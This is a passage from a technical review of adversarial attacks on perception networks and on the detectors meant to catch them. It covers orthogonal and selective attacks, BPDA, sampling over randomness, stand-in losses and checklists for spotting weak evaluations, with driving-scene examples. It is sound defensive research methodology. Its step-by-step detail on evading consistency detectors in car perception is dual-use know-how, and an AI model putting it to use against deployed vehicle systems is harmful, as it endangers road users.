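Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four detectors, each on the dataset where it performed best.

- Honeypot trains the classifier on images with small planted patterns, so that gradient attacks drift towards those patterns. It raises an alarm when the network's inner activations resemble the ones that the patterns cause.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to tell clean from attacked images by the activations in the classifier's dense layers.
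- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is the one described earlier that compares two classifiers' predictions.
- SPAM borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, and looks for unusual statistics in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives joint success rates in percent for targeted attacks with a randomly chosen wrong label. Each pair of numbers gives the rates at 5% and 50% false alarms.

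| Detector | Images | Implied by designers' own tests, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 8/255 | Selective, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 100 / 93 | 99.8 / 50.5 | 100 / 92 | 99.6 / 62.8 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13 | 37.4 / 16.3 | 83 / 44.1 | 100 / 71.8 | 100 / 86.5 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9 | 93.1 / 76.6 | 91.1 / 49.1 | 100 / 98.4 | 100 / 88.6 |
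| SPAM | ImageNet | 3 | 98.8 / 54 | not run | 100 / 62 | not run |

The measured robustness of the Honeypot detector depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Its AUC was 0.994 against FGSM, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, and its designers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks. But the orthogonal attack succeeded on every image with the same budget. For the larger budget and a 50% false alarm rate, Bryniarski and colleagues report a success rate of over 99.9% in their text and 92% in their table. The discrepancy matters little, because no car could use a detector with that many false alarms.

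At ε = 0.01, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack against Dense Layer Analysis, while the orthogonal attack did better against Honeypot, especially at a 50% false alarm rate. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and count the defense as broken on an image if either succeeds.

The evidence is strongest for Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis, because Bryniarski and colleagues sent the attacked images to the detectors' designers, who confirmed the results. It is weaker for SPAM, which Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild. They replaced its final decision stage with a small neural network, so they tested its pixel statistics but not the exact published system.

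Later results from Yun and colleagues suggest that the older weighted sum can still work better than the orthogonal attack. With ε = 8/255 and 5% false alarms, the orthogonal attack on their detector had a joint success rate of 66%, against 79% for the weighted sum with λ = 1. At 50% false alarms, the rates were 19% and 31%. The weighted attack also targeted the detector's final combined score directly, so the way of combining gradients may not explain the whole gap. Even so, an evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated the detector's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their orthogonal method blindly to new defences.

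All four detectors in the table protect image classifiers. But researchers have also tried the orthogonal attack on the check that compares edges in depth and segmentation.

### Training the detector against these attacks

A defender can respond by training the detector on the images that fool it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this with a method they call RADAR. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to label each image "clean" or "adversarial".

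Lapid and colleagues first trained this detector on clean images and ordinary PGD images, and it separated the two almost perfectly. They then trained it for another 20 passes through the training data. For each batch of clean images, they ran the orthogonal attack on the classifier and the current detector together, labelled the results "adversarial", and updated the detector on both sets of images. The attack took 100 steps with ε = 16/255. They repeated this with six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes from ImageNet.

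Before the second stage, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, the orthogonal attack succeeded on an average of 84% of CIFAR-10 images and 98% of images in the other two datasets. After the second stage, its average success rate was about 1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on the others. The highest rate for any single detector was 6%, for a selective attack on CIFAR-10. The detectors kept an AUC of 0.99 or more in most cases when Lapid and colleagues paired them with classifiers not used in their training.

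The clearest reason to doubt that RADAR is this strong comes from Lapid and colleagues' own results, where attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget ε grew. The best possible attack can't behave like this, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Success rates in that test reached 17%, presumably at a small budget. A perfect attacker at 16/255 would do at least as well against the same detector, so the near-zero rates must partly result from a weak search. An evaluator could fix this with little extra compute by starting the search at each budget from the perturbations that worked at the one below.

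Tramèr's theorem relating robust detectors to robust classifiers also gives reason to doubt RADAR's reported robustness. One of the RADAR detectors on CIFAR-10 has 5% false alarms, no recorded misses and a classifier that is wrong on 5.8% of clean images. If its robustness at 16/255 were real, it would imply a classifier with at least 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr's figure for the best 2021 classifier trained without extra data was about 79%, at the much easier budget of 4/255. Classifiers have improved since, but 89% at 8/255 would be a huge jump.

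Lapid and colleagues also tested mostly with the attack they had trained on and its close relatives. After training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value within a few steps, which they take as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the search got stuck. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report breaking thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, so a designer's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that it is robust.

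No independent re-test of RADAR appears to have been published. The nearest comparison is the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which missed about 57% of successful joint attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and caught only about 22% at a 1% false alarm rate. The 57% figure barely changed across three l∞ attack procedures, two of which the verifier had not seen in training, so a weak search is a less likely explanation. RADAR may be better, since the two designs differ in many ways, including the number of attack steps in training (7 for the verifier and 100 for RADAR). But the attacks on RADAR had twice the budget, and a difference in miss rate between 57% and almost nothing is hard to believe without an outside test.

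Lapid and colleagues say their approach avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness because the classifier never changes. In a deployed system, though, the trade-off shows up as false alarms from the detector.

### Several heads and a detector

An attacker on a multi-task driving network may have four goals, for instance wrong depth, wrong segmentation, wrong boxes and a quiet consistency detector. The orthogonal method extends to this case. While the attacker works on one goal with gradient a, the step must be orthogonal to the gradients of all the goals that the attacker wants to protect. If those gradients are the rows of a matrix B, and none of them is a combination of the others, the step is

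d = a − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B a

Removing the parts along the protected gradients one after another doesn't work, because each removal can undo the one before. If a = (1, 1, 1) and the protected gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), removing the part of a along (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 1). Then removing the part along (1, 1, 0) gives (−½, ½, 1), which is no longer orthogonal to (1, 0, 0). The full formula gives (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to both.

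A more basic difficulty is that there may be no step that improves every goal. With two goals, this happens only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero, but with three it can happen even when no two are opposite. For example, for any two of the gradients (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), some step improves both goals. But the three add up to zero, so the effects of any step on the three goals also add up to zero, and at least one goal fails to improve. Real gradients have hundreds of thousands of entries and will rarely cancel exactly, but if they nearly cancel, no step can improve all the goals by much.

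Yun and colleagues' detector is a small example of how a third goal makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to keep the detector's two scores low while also fooling the classifier. When they ran the orthogonal attack at 5% false alarms, the joint success rate was 83% against a version with only one score, whichever they kept, and 66% against the version with both. The gradients of the two scores were close to perpendicular on attacked images, with a median cosine of −0.05, so the extra difficulty didn't come from a strong conflict between them.

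Vashagh and Razavi-Far saw a similar effect from the defender's side. Their training attack had to fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and make the classifier's inner activations look typical of the target class. When they dropped the third goal, the trained verifier missed 51% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 instead of 57%. One explanation is that the third goal left less of the attack's budget for misleading the verifier, so the verifier trained on easier images. Training with the third goal did give higher accuracy on clean images.

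More goals also require more computation. A weighted sum of four terms has three relative weights to tune, so trying five values of each takes 125 runs, compared with five for a single λ. The orthogonal method has no weights to tune, but it computes a separate gradient for each goal at every step, which takes about four times as much computation as one combined gradient. Gradient sizes also differ greatly between heads, so some attacks on multi-task networks rescale the gradients.

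Another problem with selective descent is that it needs a test for when a goal is met. The test is simple for a classifier, which either outputs the target label or doesn't, but the error in a depth map is continuous. The attacker must therefore choose a threshold, such as a certain error in metres on the vehicle ahead, and an order in which to work on the unmet goals. If the order is poor, the search can cycle between goals, with each one failing again while the attacker works on the next.

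Unlike the four detectors above, consistency detectors compute their score from the same outputs that the attacker is trying to change, which may help the attacker. If the attacker only raises the error of every head, the heads will tend to move towards different wrong answers, and the detector's gradient will then oppose the heads' gradients. The conflict is smaller if the attacker picks one false scene, such as an empty road where there is really a truck, and pushes every head towards it, because the heads will agree if they all reach it. They may still disagree on the way, and the budget may run out before every head reaches the false scene.

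## Scores without a usable gradient, and how to recognise a weak attack

The joint loss and the orthogonal attack both need the gradient of the consistency score. Many consistency scores have no useful gradient because the detector computes them from finished outputs, such as label maps and boxes. Turning a network's raw numbers into those outputs involves discrete choices, and an attack that tries to follow a gradient through them makes no progress. An evaluator can easily mistake this failure for robustness.

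In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven owed their apparent strength to broken gradients, and the researchers beat six of these completely and one partly.

### Steps that block the gradient

A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability for every class, and the argmax step picks the most probable class. If a pixel has a probability of 0.6 for car and 0.4 for road, its label is car. Raising road to 0.45 changes neither the label nor any score computed from labels. When road passes 0.5, the label flips and the score jumps. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to tell which changes bring a pixel closer to flipping.

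Box suppression causes a similar problem. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a confidence. Suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes any that overlap it heavily. Deleted boxes don't affect the output, so they have no gradient. Suppose three boxes cover a truck, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the object detector reports any surviving box above 0.5. When the attacker pushes the first box below 0.8, the second box replaces it, and the search has to start again on the second box.

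Matching usually adds a hard threshold. If a box and a mask count as a pair only when they overlap by more than 0.5, raising the overlap from 0.2 to 0.4 has no effect on the score. Similarly, when the score depends on a majority vote, changing one vote has no effect unless it changes the majority. Random patches give a gradient, but it applies only to the patches drawn in that step.

Rounding can make the gradient of even a smooth calculation unusable. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence passed its networks' outputs through an exponential-type function and then took logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed those steps, changed the loss and ran the attack from several starting points, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

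### A smooth replacement on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to find how much each input value affected it. Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) keeps the forward pass exactly as the defender runs it, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step returns something close to its own input, as JPEG compression does, the replacement can be the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

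One of the seven defences wrote each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 1% at half that ε. The replacement should be used only on the backward pass, because when they used a smooth function on both passes against some defences, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely.

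For an argmax, the attacker has to decide how smooth the replacement should be. Suppose a pixel becomes "road" when its road probability p passes 0.5, and the attacker replaces the jump with the curve

1 / (1 + e^(−(p − 0.5)/0.05))

The slope of this curve is about 300 times larger at p = 0.4 than at p = 0.9, so the search concentrates on pixels that are about to flip rather than those that already have. But the slope at p = 0.01 is about 1,900 times smaller than at p = 0.4, so pixels far from flipping hardly move. A gentler curve moves those pixels too, but uses some of the budget on pixels that need no more change. One option is to start with a gentle curve and sharpen it during the search.

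Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only for steps that are already almost smooth. One detector they studied raised an alarm if the classifier's prediction changed too much under random noise, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label. Its designers had applied BPDA to the step count, inside a four-part loss with a single adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues attacked this detector without using its gradient. They made an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then used binary search to find a blend of that image and the clean one that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10 this cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% without raising any alarms.

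### Averaging over randomness

When a detector draws random numbers, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average loss by sampling:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x′, rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is a fresh draw of the detector's randomness, such as a patch position, and the attacker draws a new set at every step. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten tries.

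The averaging has to happen within each attack step. Another defence blended each input with randomly chosen images. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without blending.

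### Stand-in losses and how they mislead

The attacker can also avoid the blocking step by optimising a stand-in loss computed from values that come before it. This loss can use the raw class probabilities for segmentation, or all the box proposals for object detection. An attacker who pushes the score of every proposal covering the truck below 0.5 doesn't need to know which one non-maximum suppression would have kept. Attacks on the edge check of Klingner and colleagues and on the box–mask check of Chen and colleagues both use stand-in losses.

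A differentiable stand-in for a score can improve while the score itself stays the same. Suppose an attacker has made the object detector miss a car that covers four pixels. The segmentation has only two classes, car and road, and the consistency score is the share of the four pixels it labels "road". An obvious stand-in is the mean road probability over those pixels.

| | Road probability of the four pixels | Stand-in: mean | True score: share labelled road |
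|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Perturbation A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.695 | 50% |
| Perturbation B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% |

An attacker who maximises the mean will choose A, which gains nothing, over B, which succeeds completely. A better stand-in stops rewarding a pixel once it has flipped with a small margin to spare. For example, the attacker can minimise the sum over pixels of

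max(p_car − p_road + 0.05, 0)

This sum is 0.5 at the start, still 0.5 for A, and 0 for B. It can fall without any pixel changing label, but when it reaches 0, every pixel is labelled "road".

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, which is unrelated to consistency between outputs. They found an inconsistent loss in the evaluation of a defence that gave each class its own detector and predicted the class whose detector scored highest. Its designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising all the scores equally also does this and leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to its strongest rival. At a 5% false alarm rate, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

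A flawed stand-in sometimes works. To attack a majority vote of three networks, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities. They knew that this could reward the wrong thing, since fooling two networks is enough to win the vote. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%, so a simple stand-in is a sensible first attempt.

Another approach is to make the attacked image's raw outputs match those of a clean image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues used this on a detector that compares a classifier's class scores with and without added noise. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, and it also withstood an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that averaged over the noise, because ordinary attacks produce unusually confident predictions. With the matched scores, the detector caught only 10% to 17% of attacked images, and none when the attack also averaged over the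 noise.

Against a consistency detector, an attacker who pushes every head towards one false scene could use the network's raw outputs on a real photograph of that scene as the target. However, matching a whole scene may take a larger perturbation than hiding one vehicle, and Tramèr and colleagues expect this kind of matching to work poorly on adversarially trained networks.

### An early consistency check on road scenes

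Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, built a consistency detector that combines an argmax with random patches. A segmentation network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings, so a pixel should get the same label when the network sees it in two slightly different crops. The check works as follows:

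1. Pick a random square patch of 512 by 512 pixels, and a second one shifted by between 32 and 64 pixels in each direction.
2. Segment each patch separately and keep the labels in the area where the patches overlap.
3. Compare the two sets of labels by mean intersection over union (mIOU). For each class, this divides the number of pixels that both label maps give to the class by the number that at least one does, and then averages over classes.
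4. Repeat for K pairs of patches, average the results, and raise an alarm if the average is below the lowest value seen on a set of clean images.

Because mIOU gives every class equal weight, a small object can affect the score as much as a large one. Suppose two patches overlap in 10,000 pixels. The first patch labels 100 of them "pedestrian", the second labels only 10 of those 100 "pedestrian", and all the other labels are "road". The two maps agree on 99.1% of pixels, but the mIOU is only about 0.55. An attacker whose stand-in counts all pixels equally would think the attack had nearly succeeded.

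Xiao and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks on Cityscapes and BDD100K, two datasets of street scenes. The attacks were designed to make the networks output a completely different label map, such as a cartoon cat, a single colour or another road without cars. The consistency check had an AUC close to 100% against attackers unaware of it when it used five or more pairs of patches.

They also tried adaptive attacks. For comparison, they had built a second detector, which checks whether the segmentation stays the same when the image is blurred. Blurring is a smooth operation, so they added it to the network as an extra layer and attacked the combined network. The detector's AUC fell from near 100% to as low as 0%, meaning that attacked images looked more consistent than clean ones.

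For the patch check, their attack pushed the whole image and K randomly placed patches towards the matching parts of the target label map, drawing new patches at each step. One version used a stand-in built from raw class scores and ignored pixels that already had the target label. The design is sensible because it averages over randomness and avoids the problem in the four-pixel example. The AUC stayed near 100% in most settings, and the lowest with 50 pairs was 93%, for one network on BDD100K.

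Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the "high dimension randomness" of the check. This explanation is doubtful because four integers determine the positions of a pair of patches, and a shift of one pixel barely changes the network's input. The designers of the resizing defence made a similar argument before Athalye and colleagues broke it by sampling.

The attack also had limits. It ran for about 300 steps, with a single budget of 0.06 in root-mean-square change, or about 15 levels on the 256-level scale. One of its two versions stopped as soon as the perturbation reached that budget, whereas PGD would have projected the image back within the budget and kept searching. The attack added the gradients for the whole image and the patches with equal weight. Xiao and colleagues note that using more patches makes the attack need much more computation, but Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless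 to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

The choice of targets may also have made the attack harder. The check averages over all patches, and replacing the whole label map affects every one of them. Erasing one distant car would affect only the patches that contain it, so it would probably change the score less. None of this shows that an attacker can beat the check. Having to keep the segmentation consistent across many crops may be a real obstacle, but this test was too weak to establish that.

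### A speech detector with the same design

Tramèr and colleagues broke a detector for speech recognition that uses nearly the same idea. The detector transcribes a whole recording, then transcribes only the first part, and raises an alarm if the second transcript differs too much from the start of the first. The version hardest to attack picks the length of the first part at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. The comparison counts the letters that differ between the two texts, so it has no gradient.

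The detector's designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have recommended. Tramèr and colleagues were still confident that something was wrong with that attack, because it failed on some recordings even though the designers had put no limit on how much it could change them. An attacker with no such limit should always succeed eventually.

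Their own attack minimised

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

where f is the recogniser, t is the phrase that the attacker wants, x′_pre is the first part of the recording and t_pre is the start of the phrase. The loss L serves as a stand-in for the letter count. The attack pulls both transcripts towards the same fixed phrase. If it instead pulled the second transcript towards whatever the first one currently said, the two terms would conflict for much of the search. To handle the random length, Tramèr and colleagues attacked lengths of 25%, 50% and 75% together, and found that the result also held at lengths in between.

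The attack always produced the chosen phrase and always evaded the detector. The median largest change to the recording rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536. The detector's designers hadn't released their attack code, so nobody outside could find out why their nearly identical attack had failed. The attack's success is weaker evidence about depth and segmentation, because the speech detector compares one network with itself on the same task.

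### Tests that separate a strong defence from a weak attack

As Tramèr and colleagues found with their thirteen defences, a designer's own adaptive attack can fail simply because the search is poor. A reader therefore needs ways to recognise a poor search. Carlini and colleagues offer a checklist, but insist that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several such checks into automatic measurements. The tests that matter most for consistency detectors are these:

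1. Attack each part alone. Before running an attack, Pintor and colleagues compute the gradient on ten images, since a zero gradient or an error makes the rest pointless. An evaluator can then take images that trigger the alarm and raise the consistency score with no perception term in the loss. If this fails at a large budget, no value of λ will save the joint attack. Attacking the perception network alone is also informative. One of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks stalled at 15% accuracy, and they found that they couldn't push the classifier below 10% even without the rest of the defence.

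2. Increase the budget until the attack always works. With no limit, an attacker can replace the camera image with a clean photograph of a different road, on which the outputs agree. Even at ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, any image can become uniform grey. The defence with unstable logarithms still had nearly 40% accuracy at that budget, which could only mean that the search was failing. Success that falls as the budget grows, as in Lapid and colleagues' results, is another warning sign. This test assumes that the attacker can change everything the detector compares. If the attacker controls the camera but not the lidar, success may level off for legitimate reasons.

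3. Sweep λ until the joint success rate peaks inside the range tried. The two extremes also test the loss. If many attacked images fail to fool the perception network at λ = 0, or many still raise an alarm at a very large λ, something is wrong with that part of the loss.

4. Add steps and random starting points until the result stops changing. One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study reported 48% accuracy after attacks of ten steps. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, 50 steps to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three runs from different random starts brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves towards the clean one, reached 0% on repetition.

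5. Compare the result with attacks that should do worse. A single gradient step, random noise, and images made for another network should all succeed less often than a well-designed white-box attack. In the defence that encoded colours as ones and zeros, combined with adversarial training, images made for another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack managed only 80%. Athalye and colleagues later reached 30%.

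6. Count the images that fool the stand-in but not the real system. Pintor and colleagues found that 78% of images from one attack fooled a plain network but not the same network with JPEG compression in front of it. They rebuilt the attack using BPDA and a loss that rewards confident mistakes, and accuracy fell from 74% to about 1%.

7. Keep the best result for each image. If λ = 1 beats images 1 to 6 out of ten and λ = 10 beats images 5 to 10, each attack succeeds 60% of the time, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. If the detector is random, the evaluator should retest the chosen image with fresh randomness, because the best of many tries may just be lucky.

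The last test can also expose a software fault. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even when an earlier one had succeeded. This fault matters more for joint attacks, because a search that alternates between two goals can meet both at one step and then fail one of them at a later step.

Pintor and colleagues applied their measurements to two detectors for image classifiers whose designers had tested them with poorly tuned attacks. Correcting the problems that the measurements exposed cut accuracy under attack from 75% to 3% for one and from 77% to 1% for the other. But their version of the unlimited-budget test also failed on some images for six well-regarded robust classifiers, so a warning sign is a reason to improve the attack and does not prove that a defence is weak. A clean result doesn't prove robustness either,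 because the measurements detect only known faults.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors, and they argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defence.

Their attacks on the defence with one detector per class left 37% accuracy in one version and 11% in another. They stopped there because they judged these figures close to the defence's true accuracy under attack. Both the defence and the attack were simple, and the defence had no obvious cause of broken gradients. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

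## What extra tasks add when every head is attacked

To get past a consistency detector, an attacker has to damage several outputs with one perturbation. One argument for such detectors is that this is harder than damaging a single output, and gets harder with every output added. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with no detector present. They use an all-heads attack, in which the attacker adds up the losses of several heads and runs PGD on the total:

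L_all(x′) = w₁L₁(x′) + w₂L₂(x′) + … + w_M L_M(x′)

Here M is the number of heads attacked and each w is a weight. Any joint attack has to cause the same errors and also keep the outputs in agreement, so it needs at least as large a budget as the best all-heads attack.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues make the optimistic case in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They claim that an all-heads attack gets harder as the number of heads grows, and support this with a theorem and experiments. They also claim, based on experiments only, that a network trained on several tasks resists an attack on one head better than a network trained on that task alone.

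### How the gradients cancel

A small perturbation of l2 length ε can raise a loss by at most about ε times the length of its gradient. Mao and colleagues therefore measure vulnerability by the gradient's length. If r₁, …, r_M are the gradients of the M losses and all the weights equal 1/M, the gradient of the all-heads loss is their average, R. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in the average, so R is shorter than the individual gradients are on average.

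Suppose that each gradient has mean zero and the same average squared length σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. Then

E‖R‖² = (1/M²) · [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

The vulnerability, relative to a single task, is the square root of (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M.

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
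| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

As uncorrelated tasks are added, the vulnerability falls towards zero, and Mao and colleagues remark that nobody could fool an infinite number of them at once. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.8, the vulnerability never falls below 0.89 of its single-task value, and the second task provides about half of that small reduction.

The same factor gives the damage to each head, relative to an attack of the same size on that head alone. To do full damage to every head, the attacker must therefore enlarge the perturbation by the reciprocal of this factor. The perturbation must be 41% larger for two uncorrelated heads, but only 5% larger for two heads with a correlation of 0.8. These increases are modest, even if every assumption of the theorem holds.

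The theorem also favours largely unrelated tasks, whereas a consistency detector needs outputs that constrain each other, such as depth and segmentation at the edge of a vehicle. Related outputs don't always have correlated gradients, but heads that rely on the same image features probably often do.

### Where the assumptions matter

Mao and colleagues prove the theorem for the l2 norm, and the cancellation depends on squared lengths, although they treat the choice of norm as a matter of convenience. Under an l∞ budget, the relevant measure is instead the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

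Suppose an image has only two values. The segmentation loss depends on the first, with gradient (4, 0), and the depth loss depends on the second, with gradient (0, 4). With an l2 budget of 1, an attack on one head raises its loss by 4. An all-heads attack that splits the budget equally moves each value by 0.71 and raises each loss by 2.83. With an l∞ budget of 1, the attacker can move both values by 1 and raise both losses by 4, so the second head adds no protection even though the two gradients are perpendicular.

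If the gradients are instead spread over the whole image like random noise, the reduction is about the same under both norms. How much an extra head helps under l∞ therefore depends on whether attacking the different heads requires changing the same pixels.

The theorem also assumes that all the gradients have similar lengths. Suppose segmentation has a gradient of length 4 and depth has a perpendicular gradient of length 1. Their average has length √17/2, or about 2.06. Adding depth to a segmentation network therefore roughly halves this measure of vulnerability, while adding segmentation to a depth network roughly doubles it.

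Mao and colleagues justify assuming zero-mean gradients by saying that the network has finished training. But training reduces the gradient with respect to the weights, and a small weight gradient doesn't imply anything definite about the gradient with respect to the image.

### Results on street scenes and indoor scenes

Mao and colleagues used l∞ budgets for all their attacks, so their experiments test the general idea more than the theorem. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor images with labels for many tasks, they started with segmentation and added up to five more tasks. The length of the combined gradient fell with each addition except depth, an exception they attribute to the large range of depth values.

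One Cityscapes experiment compared networks trained on segmentation alone, on segmentation and depth, and on both plus reconstruction of the input image. A PGD attack on all heads cut the segmentation-only network's mIoU from 44.8 to 15.8. The three-task network kept 16.4, so the two extra tasks saved 0.6 of the 29 points lost. The extra tasks helped depth more, as the attack raised the depth error from 1.82 to 6.81 in the depth-only network and from 1.96 to 5.81 in the three-task network. The three-task network's error was still about three times its normal size, which would be dangerous in a car.

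On Taskonomy the gains were larger, up to 7 points of mIoU for segmentation and up to 60% lower error for other tasks. But the paper's standard PGD attack ran for only 5 steps at ε = 4/255 and 20 steps at ε = 16/255. Mao and colleagues also attacked one head at ε = 4/255 with up to 100 steps. On a depth-only Cityscapes network, the error rose from 6.96 after 10 steps to 8.81 after 20, 10.2 after 50 and 10.8 after 100, and PGD with momentum raised it to 12.0. A 5-step attack therefore greatly underestimates the vulnerability of such a network.

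In these single-head attacks, adding tasks raised the segmentation mIoU by about 1.2 points and cut the depth error by about 11%. Mao and colleagues then trained 110 two-task networks on Taskonomy, pairing each of 11 main tasks with each of the other 10, and attacked only the main task with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. The two-task network beat the single-task one in 90 of the 110, by an average of 10%.

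The results varied a lot between pairs of tasks. Under attack, segmentation had an mIoU of 19.3 when trained with depth and 13.4 when trained alone, compared with 43.2 on clean images. One kind of depth estimation became 17% worse when trained with reshading, the task of predicting how a scene would look under a different light.

The 90 out of 110 figure involves some selection, because for each pair Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the second task and kept the one that did better under attack. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have made this choice on the test images.

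Adversarial training reduced error far more than extra tasks did. On Cityscapes, it lowered the depth-only network's error under a 100-step attack from 10.8 to 2.85, while adding segmentation without adversarial training lowered it only to 9.69. When Mao and colleagues combined the two methods, the error fell to 2.61.

### A larger test with mixed results

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison more broadly. They trained 935 multi-task networks on combinations of 11 Taskonomy tasks, weighting all tasks equally. They attacked either the main task or all tasks together, and their standard attack was 25 steps of l∞ PGD at ε = 8/255 with a step size of 2/255.

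Tasks have different error measures, so they reported relative task vulnerability:

v = average over images of (error after attack − clean error) / clean error

A v of 2 means that the attack tripled the error. Depth error has no upper limit, but segmentation error is 1 minus the IoU and can't exceed 1, which also limits v. If the clean IoU is 0.5, for example, the error can at most double, so v can't exceed 1.

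Mao and colleagues' conclusions held up under l2 attacks, the norm the theorem covers. Under l∞ attacks, Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable benefit from extra tasks, whether they attacked one head or all of them. They also varied ε from 4/255 to 32/255 and found no reliable benefit above 4/255. This largely explains the disagreement about single-head attacks, since Mao and colleagues ran all 110 comparisons at 4/255.

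Larger encoders did not help either. Ghamizi and colleagues trained pairs of tasks on three families of encoder and three sizes of ResNet, a standard image network. With the two larger sizes, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than networks trained on that task alone.

Their paper overstates the l∞ result in one place by claiming that for every task the single-task network was no more vulnerable than the multi-task ones. Their table for the smaller ResNet-18 contradicts this. The figures below are relative task vulnerabilities for networks with equal task weights when the attacker targets only the task in the first column. Each range covers four partner tasks.

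| Task attacked | PGD, trained alone | PGD, trained with a partner | Auto-PGD, trained alone | Auto-PGD, trained with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Depth (z-buffer) | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 |
| Depth (Euclidean) | 6.40 | 5.93–8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 |

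Under PGD, adding a partner task made the network less vulnerable in 11 of 20 cases, so it helped sometimes but not reliably. It always helped surface normals and occlusion edges, never helped segmentation, and had mixed effects on depth.

Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size and is part of the AutoAttack suite, did far more damage than 25-step PGD to every task except segmentation, where the damage was already near its maximum. Under PGD, adding a partner task seemed to make occlusion edges up to 43% less vulnerable, but under Auto-PGD every partner task made them much more vulnerable.

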